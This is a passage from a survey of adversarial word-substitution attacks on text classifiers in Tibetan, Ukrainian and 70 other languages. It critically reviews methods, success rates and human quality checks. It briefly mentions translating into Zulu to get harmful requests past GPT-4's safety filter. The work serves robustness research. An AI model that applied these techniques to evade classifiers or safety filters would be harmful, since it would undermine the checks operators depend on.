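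### AdvTS

*Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built AdvTS, the first Tibetan benchmark of this kind, to find out which altered texts people would accept. They ran all three attacks on classifiers built from Tibetan-BERT and kept only texts in which the number of letter edits was at most 10% of the text's length. Three annotators then compared each text with its original and rated it from 1 to 5 for similarity in appearance and meaning. A text entered the benchmark only if all three gave it a 4 or 5. A 4 means that a person who looks or thinks carefully for five seconds finds only a slight change.

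| Attack | News titles accepted | Sentiment texts accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAttacker | 89 | 78 | 167 |
| TSTricker | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| TSCheater | 226 | 151 | 377 |
| All | 345 | 248 | 593 |

Five attack versions on 1,927 test texts could have produced up to 9,635 altered texts, so at least about 94% of attempts failed or did not pass the selection. English attacks fare similarly. Around 90% of the texts that 14 attacks produced for AdvGLUE, an English benchmark, were rejected.

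TSCheater supplied nearly two-thirds of AdvTS, but the selection process favoured it. The limit on letter edits removes many texts in which an attack replaced a whole syllable with a good synonym. The annotators judged appearance as well as meaning, and they did not choose a label for each text. The counts are good evidence that TSCheater's changes are hard to notice, but weaker evidence that they keep the meaning better than the other attacks' changes.

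The attacks that produced the AdvTS texts did not target CINO. Its three sizes classified between 55.7% and 57.3% of these texts correctly, averaged over the two datasets. The base version classified 48.1% of the news titles and 63.3% of the sentiment texts correctly, compared with 67.3% and 74.3% on the ordinary test sets. The largest version was only slightly better on average than the smallest.

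### Later work on Tibetan

According to Cao and colleagues' survey, which covers only papers in English, a single team had published all the studies of attacks on Tibetan models by September 2026. The team has since turned the AdvTS procedure into an interactive program so that researchers can produce new altered texts when new models or attacks appear.

*Tibetan Adversarial Sample Generation for Classification Tasks* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper written in Chinese, presents DAAttacker, which uses both vectors and the Tibetan script. The attack needs full access to the classifier and uses gradients to pick the most influential syllables. It can replace a syllable with one that has a similar vector or with a neighbour on the Tibetan keyboard, swap two syllables, or swap, insert or delete letters. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on several classifiers. The keyboard replacements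 were weak on their own, but they imitate real typing errors. They also require another small resource, the layout of a Tibetan keyboard.

Li and colleagues report that most of the altered texts have a similarity above 0.85 to the originals and conclude that the meaning survives. They calculate this similarity from the average of all the syllable vectors in each text. An average does not depend on order, so if the attack only makes two syllables trade places, the altered text always gets a perfect score.

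## Ukrainian: a synonym dictionary and the problem of inflection

Linguists have recorded the word forms of Ukrainian far more thoroughly than its synonyms. *An Electronic Ukrainian Dictionary as a Derussification Tool* (Starko and Rysin, 2025) describes VESUM, a dictionary of inflected forms that covers more than 430,000 lemmas. When Mudryi and Ignatenko rebuilt TextFooler and BERT-Attack for Ukrainian in *Precision vs. Perturbation* (2025), they had to work with a synonym dictionary of 15,000 entries. To their knowledge, nobody had tested such attacks systematically in Ukrainian.

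### Why a substitute has to match its sentence

Ukrainian has seven cases, which mark a noun's role in the sentence. Each case has a singular and a plural, so a noun can have up to 14 forms. A noun also has a fixed gender, and adjectives and words like "this" change their endings to match the noun's case, number and gender.

Suppose a reviewer writes "I am pleased with this new film". In Ukrainian, "with this new film" is цим новим фільмом (*tsym novym filmom*), with all three words in the instrumental case. An attacker wants to replace фільм, which is masculine, with its synonym стрічка (*strichka*), which is feminine. These are some possible results (the example is invented):

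| Form of the substitute | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| dictionary form | цим новим стрічка | wrong case |
| instrumental plural | цим новим стрічками | wrong number |
| instrumental singular | цим новим стрічкою | "this" and "new" still have masculine endings |
| instrumental singular, with the other words adjusted | цією новою стрічкою | none |

TextFooler's part-of-speech filter would accept all four, since every form of стрічка is a noun. The attacker can inflect the substitute to correct its case and number, but can't change a noun's gender. The attacker therefore has to reject synonyms of a different gender or change the surrounding words too. Adjectives are easier to replace because they have forms for every gender.

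Mudryi and Ignatenko inflected their substitutes with pymorphy2, a free program that Korobov (2015) presents in *Morphological Analyzer and Generator for Russian and Ukrainian Languages*. The program looks up a word in a dictionary that lists all the forms of each lemma with their grammatical labels, and returns the form with the requested labels. If the dictionary doesn't contain the word, the program guesses its inflection pattern from its ending.

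However, pymorphy2 looks at each word without its sentence, and many forms are ambiguous. For example, стрічки can mean "of the film" or "films". An attacker replacing it with фільм in "the end of the film" needs фільму, but the other reading gives фільми, which produces something like "the end films". For Russian, pymorphy2 estimates which reading is more likely from hand-labelled texts. Korobov had no comparable collection for Ukrainian, so the program gave every reading the same probability. He called its Ukrainian support experimental.

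One of Mudryi and Ignatenko's altered texts was a post about Russian attacks on the Nikopol area, which said "since morning, twice" (Від ранку – двічі). The program replaced ранку with вавку, a form of a child's word for a sore, roughly "boo-boo". Ранку is a form of both ранок ("morning") and ранка ("small wound"), and the program probably looked up a synonym for the wound. The substitute is also in the wrong case, the one ранку would have if it meant "wound".

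### A dictionary in place of adjusted vectors

TextFooler takes its synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, which nobody had made for Ukrainian. Plain fastText vectors were available, but the 15 nearest neighbours of хороший ("good") included нехороший ("not good") and поганий ("bad").

Mudryi and Ignatenko considered adjusting the vectors themselves but decided this would take too many resources. Counter-fitting is quick, so computing time can't have been the main obstacle. They had online dictionaries of synonyms and antonyms, but the lists contained errors. fastText also has a separate vector for each inflected form, so adjusting Ukrainian vectors would require many more word pairs than adjusting English ones.

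They used the synonym dictionary directly instead. It contained outdated words and some pairs that are not synonyms in modern usage, such as пес ("dog") and посіпака ("henchman"). They removed badly formatted entries, duplicates and words that differed only in grammatical form, and used the antonym dictionary to remove opposites. They also added some synonyms by hand from the official online version of a dictionary published in 1999, and reviewed part of the result. The cleaned dictionary has a median of 16 synonyms per word, and the attack uses at most 200.

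A wordnet would have grouped the synonyms by sense. But Mudryi and Laba (2025) report in *From Benchmark to Better Embeddings* that a recently released Ukrainian wordnet has only one lemma per synset, so it contains no synonyms. Another, Ukrajinet, has 153,683 entries in 124,214 synsets, which means many of its synsets probably contain only one word.

### The two rebuilt attacks

| Part | English version | Ukrainian version | Reason for the change |
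|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler: synonyms | adjusted word vectors | cleaned dictionary | no adjusted vectors |
| TextFooler: word form | no inflection step | pymorphy2 | the dictionary mostly lists lemmas |
| TextFooler: meaning check | Universal Sentence Encoder | multilingual encoder, minimum similarity 0.7 | the English encoder does not cover Ukrainian |
| BERT-Attack: candidates | BERT | XLM-R | it works well in Ukrainian |
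| BERT-Attack: split words | tries combinations of word pieces | suggests only whole words | combinations rarely gave valid words |

The last change also follows from inflection. A Ukrainian word often ends in a piece that marks case, number or gender, so combining pieces from different suggestions can attach an ending to a stem that doesn't take it. Mudryi and Ignatenko tried many settings without success, and the search was slow.

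The new BERT-Attack discards suggestions that contain non-Ukrainian letters or are only another form of the original word. It also requires a fastText cosine similarity above 0.33, which removes unrelated words but doesn't reliably remove opposites, since the vectors for "bad" and "good" are close together.

For each word, the attack takes XLM-R's 128 most probable suggestions but keeps only those with a probability above 0.04. The probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 24 suggestions can pass. Usually far fewer will, because the original word is still in the sentence and probably gets most of the probability. This helps explain why the attack needs only about a third as many queries as the dictionary attack.

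### Results on three datasets

Mudryi and Ignatenko used about 15,000 shopping and travel site reviews rated from 1 to 5, 150,000 news headlines in five topics, and 3,800 Telegram posts labelled as manipulative or not. They trained three classifiers on each dataset. One used Ukr-RoBERTa, a model trained on Ukrainian, and the other two used multilingual models, XLM-R and a sentence encoder they call SBERT.

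They began with a simpler attack that changes only one word. It tries every dictionary synonym for the 1,000 most frequent words and keeps the swap that does the most damage. The last three columns give the fall in accuracy in percentage points:

| Texts | Classifier | Accuracy before | One swap | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Ukr-RoBERTa | 76.28% | 12.63 | 40.27 | 12.97 |
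| Reviews | XLM-R | 77.91% | 9.08 | 28.18 | 10.64 |
| Reviews | SBERT | 77.58% | 10.56 | 27.88 | 12.79 |
| News | Ukr-RoBERTa | 98.83% or 88.55% | 2.69 | 15.38 | 19.89 |
| News | XLM-R | 93.52% | 5.74 | 10.57 | 24.42 |
| News | SBERT | 93.46% | 5.22 | 10.79 | 27.03 |
| Posts | Ukr-RoBERTa | 81.41% | 5.32 | 33.76 | 23.03 |
| Posts | XLM-R | 80.10% | 2.83 | 32.72 | 18.58 |
| Posts | SBERT | 81.67% | 7.11 | 36.64 | 24.60 |

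The paper gives two different figures for Ukr-RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered headlines. It uses 98.83% to calculate the drop under BERT-Attack and 88.55% for TextFooler. If 98.83% is correct, TextFooler's drop should be 25.66 points instead of 15.38. If 88.55% is correct, BERT-Attack's drop should be 9.61 points, the smallest in its column, instead of 19.89.

Mudryi and Ignatenko expected Ukr-RoBERTa to be the most robust because it was made for Ukrainian. But under TextFooler attacks, it lost the most accuracy on reviews and news, and the second most on posts.

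The review classifiers were weak even before the attacks. About 71% of the reviews have five stars, so a program that always answered "five" would be only five to seven percentage points less accurate than they were. An attack also counts as successful if it changes the rating at all, even from five stars to four. The swaps that most often changed a label included "good" to "not bad" for TextFooler and "wonderful" to "good" for BERT-Attack, and a person might well take off a star for either.

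On headlines, BERT-Attack was more effective than TextFooler with only a third of the queries. Its most frequent successful swaps include "billion" to "million" and "Lviv region" to "Donbas". It also changed "Poland and France" to "Ukraine and France" in a headline about building a tank. A synonym dictionary would offer few replacements for such names and numbers, which may be why TextFooler did worse on headlines.

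The Ukrainian TextFooler succeeded on 11% to 53% of correctly classified texts, compared with about 87% for the original TextFooler on English film-review sentences. The candidate substitutes, filters and tasks all differ, so these figures don't show that Ukrainian classifiers are more robust.

Walkowiak, Klonowski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Robustness in Inflectional Languages*, made a more direct comparison between English and two languages related to Ukrainian. They ran TextFooler and a version that takes inflected synonyms from a wordnet, with the same multilingual encoder and a minimum similarity of 0.9. These are the falls in accuracy in points:

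| Texts | Language | TextFooler | Wordnet version |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | English | 8.44 | 2.78 |
| Film reviews | English | 19.69 | 9.38 |
| Wikipedia topics | Polish | 8.54 | 5.10 |
| Consumer reviews | Polish | 9.72 | 4.13 |
| News topics | Czech | 10.84 | 0.86 |
| Film reviews | Czech | 22.62 | 1.84 |

In topic classification, TextFooler did slightly less damage in English than in Polish or Czech, but on reviews it did about twice as much in English as in Polish. So there is no consistent sign that inflection by itself makes a classifier easier or harder to attack. The source of synonyms mattered more. The wordnet version always did less damage, and in Czech it did almost none. Its substitutes may have been better, or the wordnet may have offered too few of them. Walkowiak and colleagues judged quality only with automatic scores, which aren't enough to tell which explanation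 is right.

### GPT-4o on the same texts

Mudryi and Ignatenko also gave 3,600 of the successful altered texts to GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, with a few worked examples in each prompt. They compared its accuracy on these texts with its accuracy on the originals:

| Texts | Attack | Originals | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | TextFooler | 44.00% | 29.00% | 15.00 |
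| News | TextFooler | 61.83% | 61.00% | 0.83 |
| Posts | TextFooler | 80.00% | 73.12% | 6.88 |
| Reviews | BERT-Attack | 28.83% | 21.00% | 7.83 |
| News | BERT-Attack | 62.83% | 52.00% | 10.83 |
| Posts | BERT-Attack | 71.95% | 64.20% | 7.75 |

The abstract reports drops of 6.9 to 15.0 points, but this range omits the 0.83-point drop for headlines altered by TextFooler. TextFooler's swaps hardly affected GPT-4o, with a net change of five headlines in 600.

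In the other five cases the drop is real, but its cause is less clear. Mudryi and Ignatenko conclude that even large language models are vulnerable to changes that preserve the meaning. If the changes altered the meaning, GPT-4o may have been right to change its answer. The model also disagreed with most of the ratings on the unchanged reviews, so the ratings are a poor standard for testing it.

### What the manual check found

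Mudryi and Ignatenko reviewed 900 altered examples, 100 for each attack on each dataset. They accepted a replacement if it kept both the meaning and the grammatical form of the original word:

| Attack | Texts | Acceptable | Wrong meaning | Wrong grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One swap | Reviews | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| One swap | News | 28% | 64% | 8% |
| One swap | Posts | 23% | 68% | 9% |
| TextFooler | Reviews | 51% | 40% | 9% |
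| TextFooler | News | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| TextFooler | Posts | 38% | 57% | 5% |
| BERT-Attack | Reviews | 40% | 54% | 6% |
| BERT-Attack | News | 36% | 61% | 3% |
| BERT-Attack | Posts | 42% | 58% | 0% |

TextFooler produced a higher share of acceptable replacements than BERT-Attack on reviews and news, but a lower share on posts. Its share ranged from 38% to 51%, compared with 36% to 42% for BERT-Attack. BERT-Attack made fewer grammatical errors on all three datasets, so the paper's claim that it achieved the highest overall quality holds for grammar but not for quality as a whole.

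Far more replacements had the wrong meaning than the wrong grammar, so the inflection step seems to have worked fairly well. However, each replacement got only one label, so some of those with the wrong meaning may also have been ungrammatical.

Many of the wrong meanings occur because the attack ignores which sense of a word is being used. A headline about who had the most beautiful racing car included the phrase "teams of Formula 1" (Команди Формули-1). Команда can mean either "team" or "command", and the dictionary listed повеління, a synonym only for "command". After the substitution, "commands of Formula 1" were presenting the new cars, and the predicted topic changed from sport to technology. Correct inflection doesn't prevent such errors, because повеління can have the right case and number and still have the wrong meaning. Mudryi and Ignatenko recommend adding a program that identifies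 the sense of a word in context, and one already exists for Ukrainian.

BERT-Attack uses the context but makes a different kind of error. In a review praising a "very nice cookie" as fresh and aromatic, it replaced печиво ("cookie") with молоко ("milk"). Both nouns are neuter, so the adjectives still agree and the new sentence is grammatical. Agreement rules out nouns of the wrong gender, but it doesn't distinguish synonyms from other foods.

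The standard for acceptable replacements was also fairly generous. One example the paper lists as good changes a complaint that a water filter "absolutely doesn't work" to "practically doesn't work", which raises the predicted rating from one star to two. Another replaces "is preparing" with "wants" in a sentence about a government sending tanks.

### Letting a language model choose from the dictionary

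Mudryi and Laba tried to improve the substitutes for a different task, finding the photo that matches a Ukrainian caption. They compared the dictionary with GPT-4o, and with a hybrid method in which GPT-4o selects suitable words from the dictionary and inflects them. They checked 500 replacements from each method by hand:

| Source of substitutes | Correct | Wrong grammar | Wrong meaning | Right photo ranked first |
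|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original captions) | – | – | – | 32.1% |
| Dictionary | 35.2% | 27.6% | 37.2% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.6% | 2.4% | 13.0% | 10.9% |
| Hybrid | 90.4% | 1.2% | 8.4% | 16.8% |

GPT-4o often replaced a word with a more general or loosely related one, such as "friend" for "dog". The dictionary supplied rarer synonyms but also the insult свинюка ("swine"). The hybrid method's suggestions for "dog" included пес and цуцик ("puppy"), but also the adjective псиний ("doggish"), which can't replace a noun. The three methods ranked in the same order in Czech.

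GPT-4o made surprisingly few grammatical errors, given how poorly language models do on harder tests of Ukrainian. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark by professional linguists on which the strongest large model answered only 59.6% of the questions correctly. But each question can require up to a dozen judgments, so a model can get many questions wrong even if it gets most word forms right.

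The dictionary lowered the share of captions with the right photo ranked first by 24.5 percentage points. The hybrid method's better substitutes reduced that drop by more than a third, to 15.3 points. Much of the remaining drop seems to come from the model's poor handling of less common words. It recognized велосипед, the usual word for "bicycle", but had trouble with the rarer synonym ровер, which it splits into two pieces.

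### How much of the drop comes from the classifiers

Mudryi and Ignatenko's manual check allows a rough estimate. If the reviewed examples are typical, and each verdict applies to the whole altered text, the part of the drop that comes from acceptable substitutions is the total drop multiplied by the acceptable share. For TextFooler on reviews, this gives between 27.88 × 0.51 ≈ 14 and 40.27 × 0.51 ≈ 21 points:

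| Texts | TextFooler: total drop | With acceptable substitutions | BERT-Attack: total drop | With acceptable substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 28–40 | 14–21 | 11–13 | 4–5 |
| News | 11–15 | 4–6 | 20–27 | 7–10 |
| Posts | 33–37 | 12–14 | 19–25 | 8–10 |

These figures are too high if the verdicts apply to single words, because one bad substitution can spoil a text. TextFooler changed three or four words in an average review. If each substitution independently has a 51% chance of being acceptable, a review with four substitutions has about a 7% chance (0.51⁴) of all four being acceptable. In an average post it changed eight to ten words, so almost no post would contain only acceptable substitutions. In English, Hauser and colleagues similarly estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning. BERT-Attack changed about one word per review, so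 the estimate for it, four to five points, is the most reliable in the table.

On the other hand, a substitution can change the meaning without changing the correct label. The review of the delicious milk is as enthusiastic as the review of the cookie, and the headline about the "commands of Formula 1" is still about sport. A classifier that changes its answer in such cases has made a mistake, even though the replacement word is not a synonym. The check did not establish the correct label for each altered text, so it can't show how many of the rejected substitutions exposed such errors.

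## Seventy languages: TextFooler without most of its filters

Mudryi and Ignatenko adapted TextFooler to Ukrainian by replacing its English components. Lent extended the attack to 70 languages and language varieties by leaving out the components that are unavailable for most of them. Most of these languages had never appeared in such a study. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), by Lent and five colleagues, sampled 80 papers on the security of language technology. English appeared in 97% of them, and the sample covered only 22 natural languages.

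Ranking the success rates from the Arabic, Bangla, Chinese, Tibetan and Ukrainian studies makes little sense because each study used its own candidates, filters and texts. Using the same attack for every language removes only some of these differences.

### The parts left out

| Part of the attack | Original TextFooler | 70-language version | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words to leave alone | English stop words | none | most languages have no list |
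| Source of candidates | 50 nearest words in counter-fitted vectors | 50 nearest words in fastText vectors | fastText covers all 70 languages |
| Minimum cosine between words | 0.7 | 0.6 | fastText was not designed for finding synonyms |
| Part-of-speech filter | spaCy's tagger | none | ready taggers existed for only 45 of the 70 |
| Sentence check | Universal Sentence Encoder | none | most of the languages had no encoder |
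| Final choice | the label-changing text closest in meaning | the first text that changes the label | follows from the missing encoder |

The attack still ranked words by deletion. It changed 14% of the words on average, or about three words in a 21-word sentence, a rate similar to the original TextFooler's.

Lent dropped the filters in every language, including those that have the tools to run them. For Bangla, Ahmed and colleagues could use LaBSE to compare sentences, and the Arabic attack had both a tagger and an encoder. Dropping the filters everywhere makes the comparison between languages fairer, but it also makes the English attack much looser than TextFooler, and in English looser filters raise the success rate a lot.

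### What fastText returns instead of synonyms

Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages*, trained the fastText vectors on Wikipedia and on web pages collected by the non-profit Common Crawl. Each word's vector is the sum of one vector for the word itself and one for every five-letter sequence in it. "Planet" and "planets" both contain "plane" and "lanet", so the vectors for those sequences are part of both sums. The misspelling "planett" contains them too, and it appears on web pages in the same contexts as the correct spelling. An attacker who uses fastText as a thesaurus will therefore get inflected forms and typing errors, as well as the opposites that unadjusted vectors return.

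The vectors also vary in quality. Grave and colleagues tested them in ten languages with analogies such as "Paris is to France as Berlin is to what?" They computed

vector(France) − vector(Paris) + vector(Berlin)

and checked whether the nearest remaining word was "Germany". These are some of the results, with each language's group in the 70-language study:

| Language | Group | Web text, billions of tokens | Analogies correct |
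|---|---|---|---|
| German | high-resource | 65.6 | 72.9% |
| Chinese | high-resource | 30.2 | 78.4% |
| Polish | medium-resource | 21.9 | 67.9% |
| Finnish | medium-resource | 6.1 | 70.3% |
| Hindi | medium-resource | 1.9 | 32.1% |

The questions differed between languages, so the gap between Hindi and the others is only a rough measure. Still, Grave and colleagues conclude that the vectors are "much lower" in quality for low-resource languages. Their example is Hindi, which Lent counts as medium-resource, and they tested none of the languages in the low-resource group.

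Using a threshold of 0.6 everywhere causes a further problem. The vectors of a language can have a component in common that says nothing about the meaning of individual words. *Multi-SimLex* (2020), which collected ratings of word similarity in 12 languages, describes methods for removing it, but Lent does not mention using one. If this common component makes up a share *a* of every vector's squared length, and the remaining parts of two vectors have cosine *s*, the cosine of the full vectors is

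*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*.

Suppose *a* is 0.1 in one language and 0.4 in another. Two words would need an *s* of at least 0.56 to pass the threshold in the first language but only 0.33 in the second, so the same threshold would accept much looser matches there.

Even the human ratings that researchers could use to set a threshold vary between languages. In *Multi-SimLex*, Spanish speakers rated *banco* ("bank") and *asiento* ("seat") as more similar than speakers of other languages rated the equivalent words, because *banco* also means "bench".

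Poor vectors could raise or lower the success rate, depending on how many words pass the threshold.

### The texts and the classifiers

Lent used two datasets for topic classification. SIB200 has sentences from Wikimedia's news, travel and children's sites, and Taxi1500 has verses from the Bible. Each contains the same material translated into every language.

| | SIB200 | Taxi1500 |
|---|---|---|
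| Topics | 7 | 6 |
| Average words per text, in English | 21 | 28 |
| Training texts | 701 | 860 |
| Texts available for attack | 303 | 217 |

For English, the usual film-review dataset has 25,000 training texts that average 215 words, so these datasets are tiny by comparison.

Four of the eight models tested come from the Goldfish collection. Each covers one language and was trained on 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 megabytes of text. The other four are multilingual BERT, two sizes of XLM-R, and Glot500, which covers 511 languages. Lent trained each model three times per language and dataset, producing more than 3,000 classifiers. Lent attacked only texts that a classifier had labelled correctly, 134 on average.

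The groups follow Joshi and colleagues' 2020 classification of languages by the amount of data available. Of the 70 languages, 29 are low-resource, 33 medium-resource and 8 high-resource. The study's main comparison covers only the 45 languages that all eight models support, which are not the same 45 that have taggers. Only eight of its entries are low-resource, and they represent seven languages: Marathi, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Telugu, Kyrgyz and Norwegian. Norwegian is counted twice, as "Norwegian" and "Norwegian Bokmål", with the same test texts and word vectors.

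This is an odd sample of low-resource languages. Five of the seven are from India, and Norwegian has far more digital text than is typical of a low-resource language. The comparison also included only languages with enough text for the largest Goldfish model, so it left out Yoruba, Irish and Haitian Creole, among others.

### Translating into Zulu and back

For comparison, Lent also machine-translated each text into Zulu and back, then gave the result to the classifier. A well-known attack had already used Zulu to get harmful requests past GPT-4's safety filter, and Zulu is not closely related to any of the 70 languages. The translation model, NLLB, covers all 70.

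Round-trip translation makes one altered version of a text without consulting the classifier, whereas TextFooler tries one version after another until the label changes. The extra attempts alone can make TextFooler's success rate much higher. If each altered version had a 2% chance of changing the label, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of 25 versions would change it is 1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40%. Real attempts are not independent, but TextFooler could still have a higher success rate without its individual changes being more damaging.

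Translation may also change text only mildly. *Lost In Translation* (Bhandari and Chen, 2023) found that six English attacks lost much of their effect when their output went through round-trip translation. Translation programs probably weaken the attacks by replacing odd words with common ones. Lent notes that translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and warns that researchers who test only with translation may underestimate the danger in smaller languages. This warning seems right, though part of TextFooler's higher success here comes from its missing filters.

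### Success rates by resource level

These are the success rates against the larger XLM-R in the 45-language comparison, with the spread in percentage points:

| Texts | Attack | Low-resource | Medium-resource | High-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIB200 | TextFooler | 39% ± 8 | 34% ± 5 | 26% ± 11 |
| SIB200 | Round trip | 13% ± 2 | 15% ± 5 | 11% ± 3 |
| Taxi1500 | TextFooler | 58% ± 15 | 64% ± 11 | 58% ± 14 |
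| Taxi1500 | Round trip | 20% ± 5 | 23% ± 11 | 18% ± 8 |

Only the first row shows success falling steadily as resources increase. In the other three, medium-resource languages were the most vulnerable, and on Bible verses TextFooler did equally well in low- and high-resource languages.

On SIB200, the classifiers were almost equally accurate before the attack, at 88%, 89% and 89%. The attack reduced their accuracy to about 54%, 59% and 66%. So accuracy before the attack does not explain why the low-resource languages did worse.

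Chance could explain some of these differences but probably not all. If the spreads are standard deviations across languages, the standard error of the gap between low- and high-resource languages on SIB200 is

√(8²/8 + 11²/7) ≈ 5 points.

The 13-point gap is about 2.6 standard errors, which would be fairly strong evidence if the languages were independent. But Norwegian appears twice, and most of the others are from one region. On Taxi1500, the 6-point gap between low- and medium-resource languages is only about one standard error.

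Word boundaries could explain part of the SIB200 gap. Chinese and Japanese are two of the seven high-resource languages, and Lent describes no step for splitting unspaced text into words. Grave and colleagues used segmentation programs for both languages before training the vectors, so an attack that splits the text differently may find no good neighbours. Suppose the attack succeeded only 10% of the time in these two languages. The other five would then have to average about 32%, nearly the medium-resource rate, to reach the overall 26%. The spread would be about 10 points, close to the reported 11. This is only a guess, but it shows how much two languages can affect an average of seven.

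Lent also reports averages across the full set of 70, excluding languages absent from a model's training data. XLM-R's training data covered 17 of the 29 low-resource entries. On SIB200, TextFooler's success rate was 53% in low-resource, 35% in medium-resource and 24% in high-resource languages. The rates for round-trip translation were 19%, 15% and 11%, so the order is now the same for both attacks.

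But the low-resource classifiers in this comparison were also less accurate before the attack, at 79% versus 89% in the other groups. Translation quality is probably lower for low-resource languages too, and a bad translation can change the label because it changes the meaning. The agreement between the two attacks therefore does not prove that the classifiers are the only cause.

### Comparing classifiers within a language

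The study gives clearer results about which model to use, because the vectors, the threshold and the missing filters are the same for every model in a given language. These are the averages for the eight low-resource entries on SIB200:

| Model | Accuracy before attack | TextFooler's success |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 5 MB | 35% | 84% |
| Goldfish, 100 MB | 82% | 56% |
| Goldfish, 1,000 MB | 86% | 50% |
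| Multilingual BERT | 78% | 57% |
| Glot500 | 79% | 42% |
| XLM-R, large | 88% | 39% |

Replacing the weakest classifier with the strongest lowered the attack's success rate by 45 points, more than the 13-point gap between low- and high-resource languages. Poor vectors can't explain this drop, because the attack used the same vectors against both classifiers. The comparison is imperfect because the weaker classifier labelled fewer texts correctly, which left fewer texts to attack.

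Lent concludes that size and multilingual training both make a model harder to attack. Glot500 is smaller and less accurate than the larger XLM-R, but it was about as hard to attack on SIB200 and harder on Taxi1500. Lent acknowledges that Glot500's training data may have included the Bible and Wikimedia texts used in the test. This makes its advantage on Taxi1500's Bible verses hard to interpret.

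Lent also describes the 100 MB and 1,000 MB Goldfish models as more secure than multilingual BERT. This is true of the 1,000 MB model on SIB200, but on Taxi1500, TextFooler succeeded slightly more often against it than against multilingual BERT in all three groups, for example 65% compared with 63% in low-resource languages.

Training on a few related languages did not consistently help. Lent tested IndicBERT for Indian languages, SlavicBERT, and CINO, the model behind the Tibetan classifiers. Some did better than monolingual models of similar size and some did worse, but they seldom beat the large multilingual models. CINO did badly on Kazakh because it had learned the language in Arabic script and the test texts were in Cyrillic.

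### What the speakers found

For each of eight languages, Lent had one native or highly proficient speaker compare ten altered SIB200 texts with their originals. The languages were English, Chinese, Hindi, Hungarian, Bangla, Danish, Haitian Creole and Norwegian.

| Judgment | Texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Change: synonym | 29 | 36.25% |
| Change: other | 26 | 32.5% |
| Change: typo | 20 | 25% |
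| Change: synonym and typo | 5 | 6.25% |
| Quality: fluent and grammatical | 29 | 36.25% |
| Quality: awkward but grammatical | 25 | 31.25% |
| Quality: ungrammatical only | 13 | 16.25% |
| Quality: awkward and ungrammatical | 13 | 16.25% |
| Original label still fits | 75 | 93.75% |

The typos are unsurprising with fastText. The "other" changes included wrong cases and verb forms, antonyms, and what the speakers called linguistic noise. The instructions defined even "synonym" loosely, to include any word used in a similar context.

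Few of the changes were plain synonyms, but nearly all the texts still fit their original labels. This is partly because the labels are topics, and a sentence about planets is still about science after an attack replaces "large" with "small". In one of the five doubtful cases, the attack replaced "people" with "tourists", so a science text could also have been labeled travel.

The question was also lenient. The speakers, who all worked in language technology, saw the original text and its correct label, and had to say whether the changes could lead "a reasonably-trained classifier" to give a different label. They were instructed to answer no if the general topic was the same and the changes were not too serious. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' English study, by contrast, readers had to choose a label themselves.

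With 80 texts, a result of 93.75% is compatible with a true share from about 86% to 97%. Only 20 of the texts were in low-resource languages, and nobody checked the Bible verses or the round-trip translations.

### Whether the attack is still useful

Lent argues that the altered texts are useful for testing in medium- and low-resource languages, though less so in high-resource ones, because the texts' correct labels stay the same and many lower-resource languages have no grammar or spelling checker. This makes practical sense, since an operator without a grammar checker can't easily screen out clumsy sentences, and real users make typing errors. If a typo makes the classifier label a science text as sports, the classifier has made a mistake, even if the attack was meant to insert a synonym.

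The objection is that the success rate now combines the weakness of the classifier, the lack of filters and the quality of the word vectors. How much this matters depends on which altered texts should count as successful attacks. If the 80 checked texts were typical of every group, the low-resource rate on SIB200 would fall from 39% to 37% counting only texts that kept their label, and to 14% counting only fluent and grammatical texts. The 37% figure is useful for testing whether the classifier makes mistakes, and the 14% figure is useful for assessing attacks that readers won't notice.

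Lost labels alone probably don't explain the gap between low- and high-resource languages. Even if all five doubtful texts had come from the 20 in Haitian Creole and Norwegian, 15 of those 20 (75%) would have kept their label. The adjusted low-resource rate would be 39% × 0.75 ≈ 29%, still above the unadjusted 26% for high-resource languages. But the 39% doesn't include Haitian Creole, and 20 texts are too few to be sure.

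Differences in the number of candidates are harder to rule out. The study does not report how many words passed the threshold in each language, so a language could look more vulnerable just because it had more candidates. Lent could partly separate these effects by running the attack with and without the part-of-speech filter, using the 45 available taggers. If the filter greatly lowered the attack's success rate in only some languages, that would show where its absence had mattered.

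Lent acknowledges that the comparison across languages is imperfect because the number of attacked texts varies and the models differ in design as well as size. Using the same material, training sizes and search procedure rules out some explanations, such as easier topics in one language. But it does not ensure that a cosine threshold of 0.6 is equally strict in every language, or that a translation into Zulu is as strict as one into another language. The SIB200 results therefore suggest that low-resource classifiers are easier to attack, but give no reliable estimate of how much easier.

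### Later studies

Lent posted the study as a preprint in July 2025, and Aalborg University still listed it only as a preprint in May 2026. Lent is also a member of a project on the security of language models, which the university lists as running until August 2030.

Later work in other settings supports the caution about comparing languages. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) used BERT to replace words in entailment questions. Llama was less robust in Spanish and French than in Greek and Thai, although Spanish and French have more resources and are closer to English. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced, was about equally accurate in every language after the attack, partly because it often answered "neutral". Its similar scores therefore did not mean that it handled the languages equally well.

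*DetectRL-X* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text against eight kinds of attack in several languages. The detectors' average F1 score ranged from 39% under a paraphrasing model, the most damaging attack, to 58% under back-translation. It varied less between languages, from 41.1% in Russian to 46.8% in Chinese. The choice of attack mattered more than the language, and translation again did comparatively little damage.

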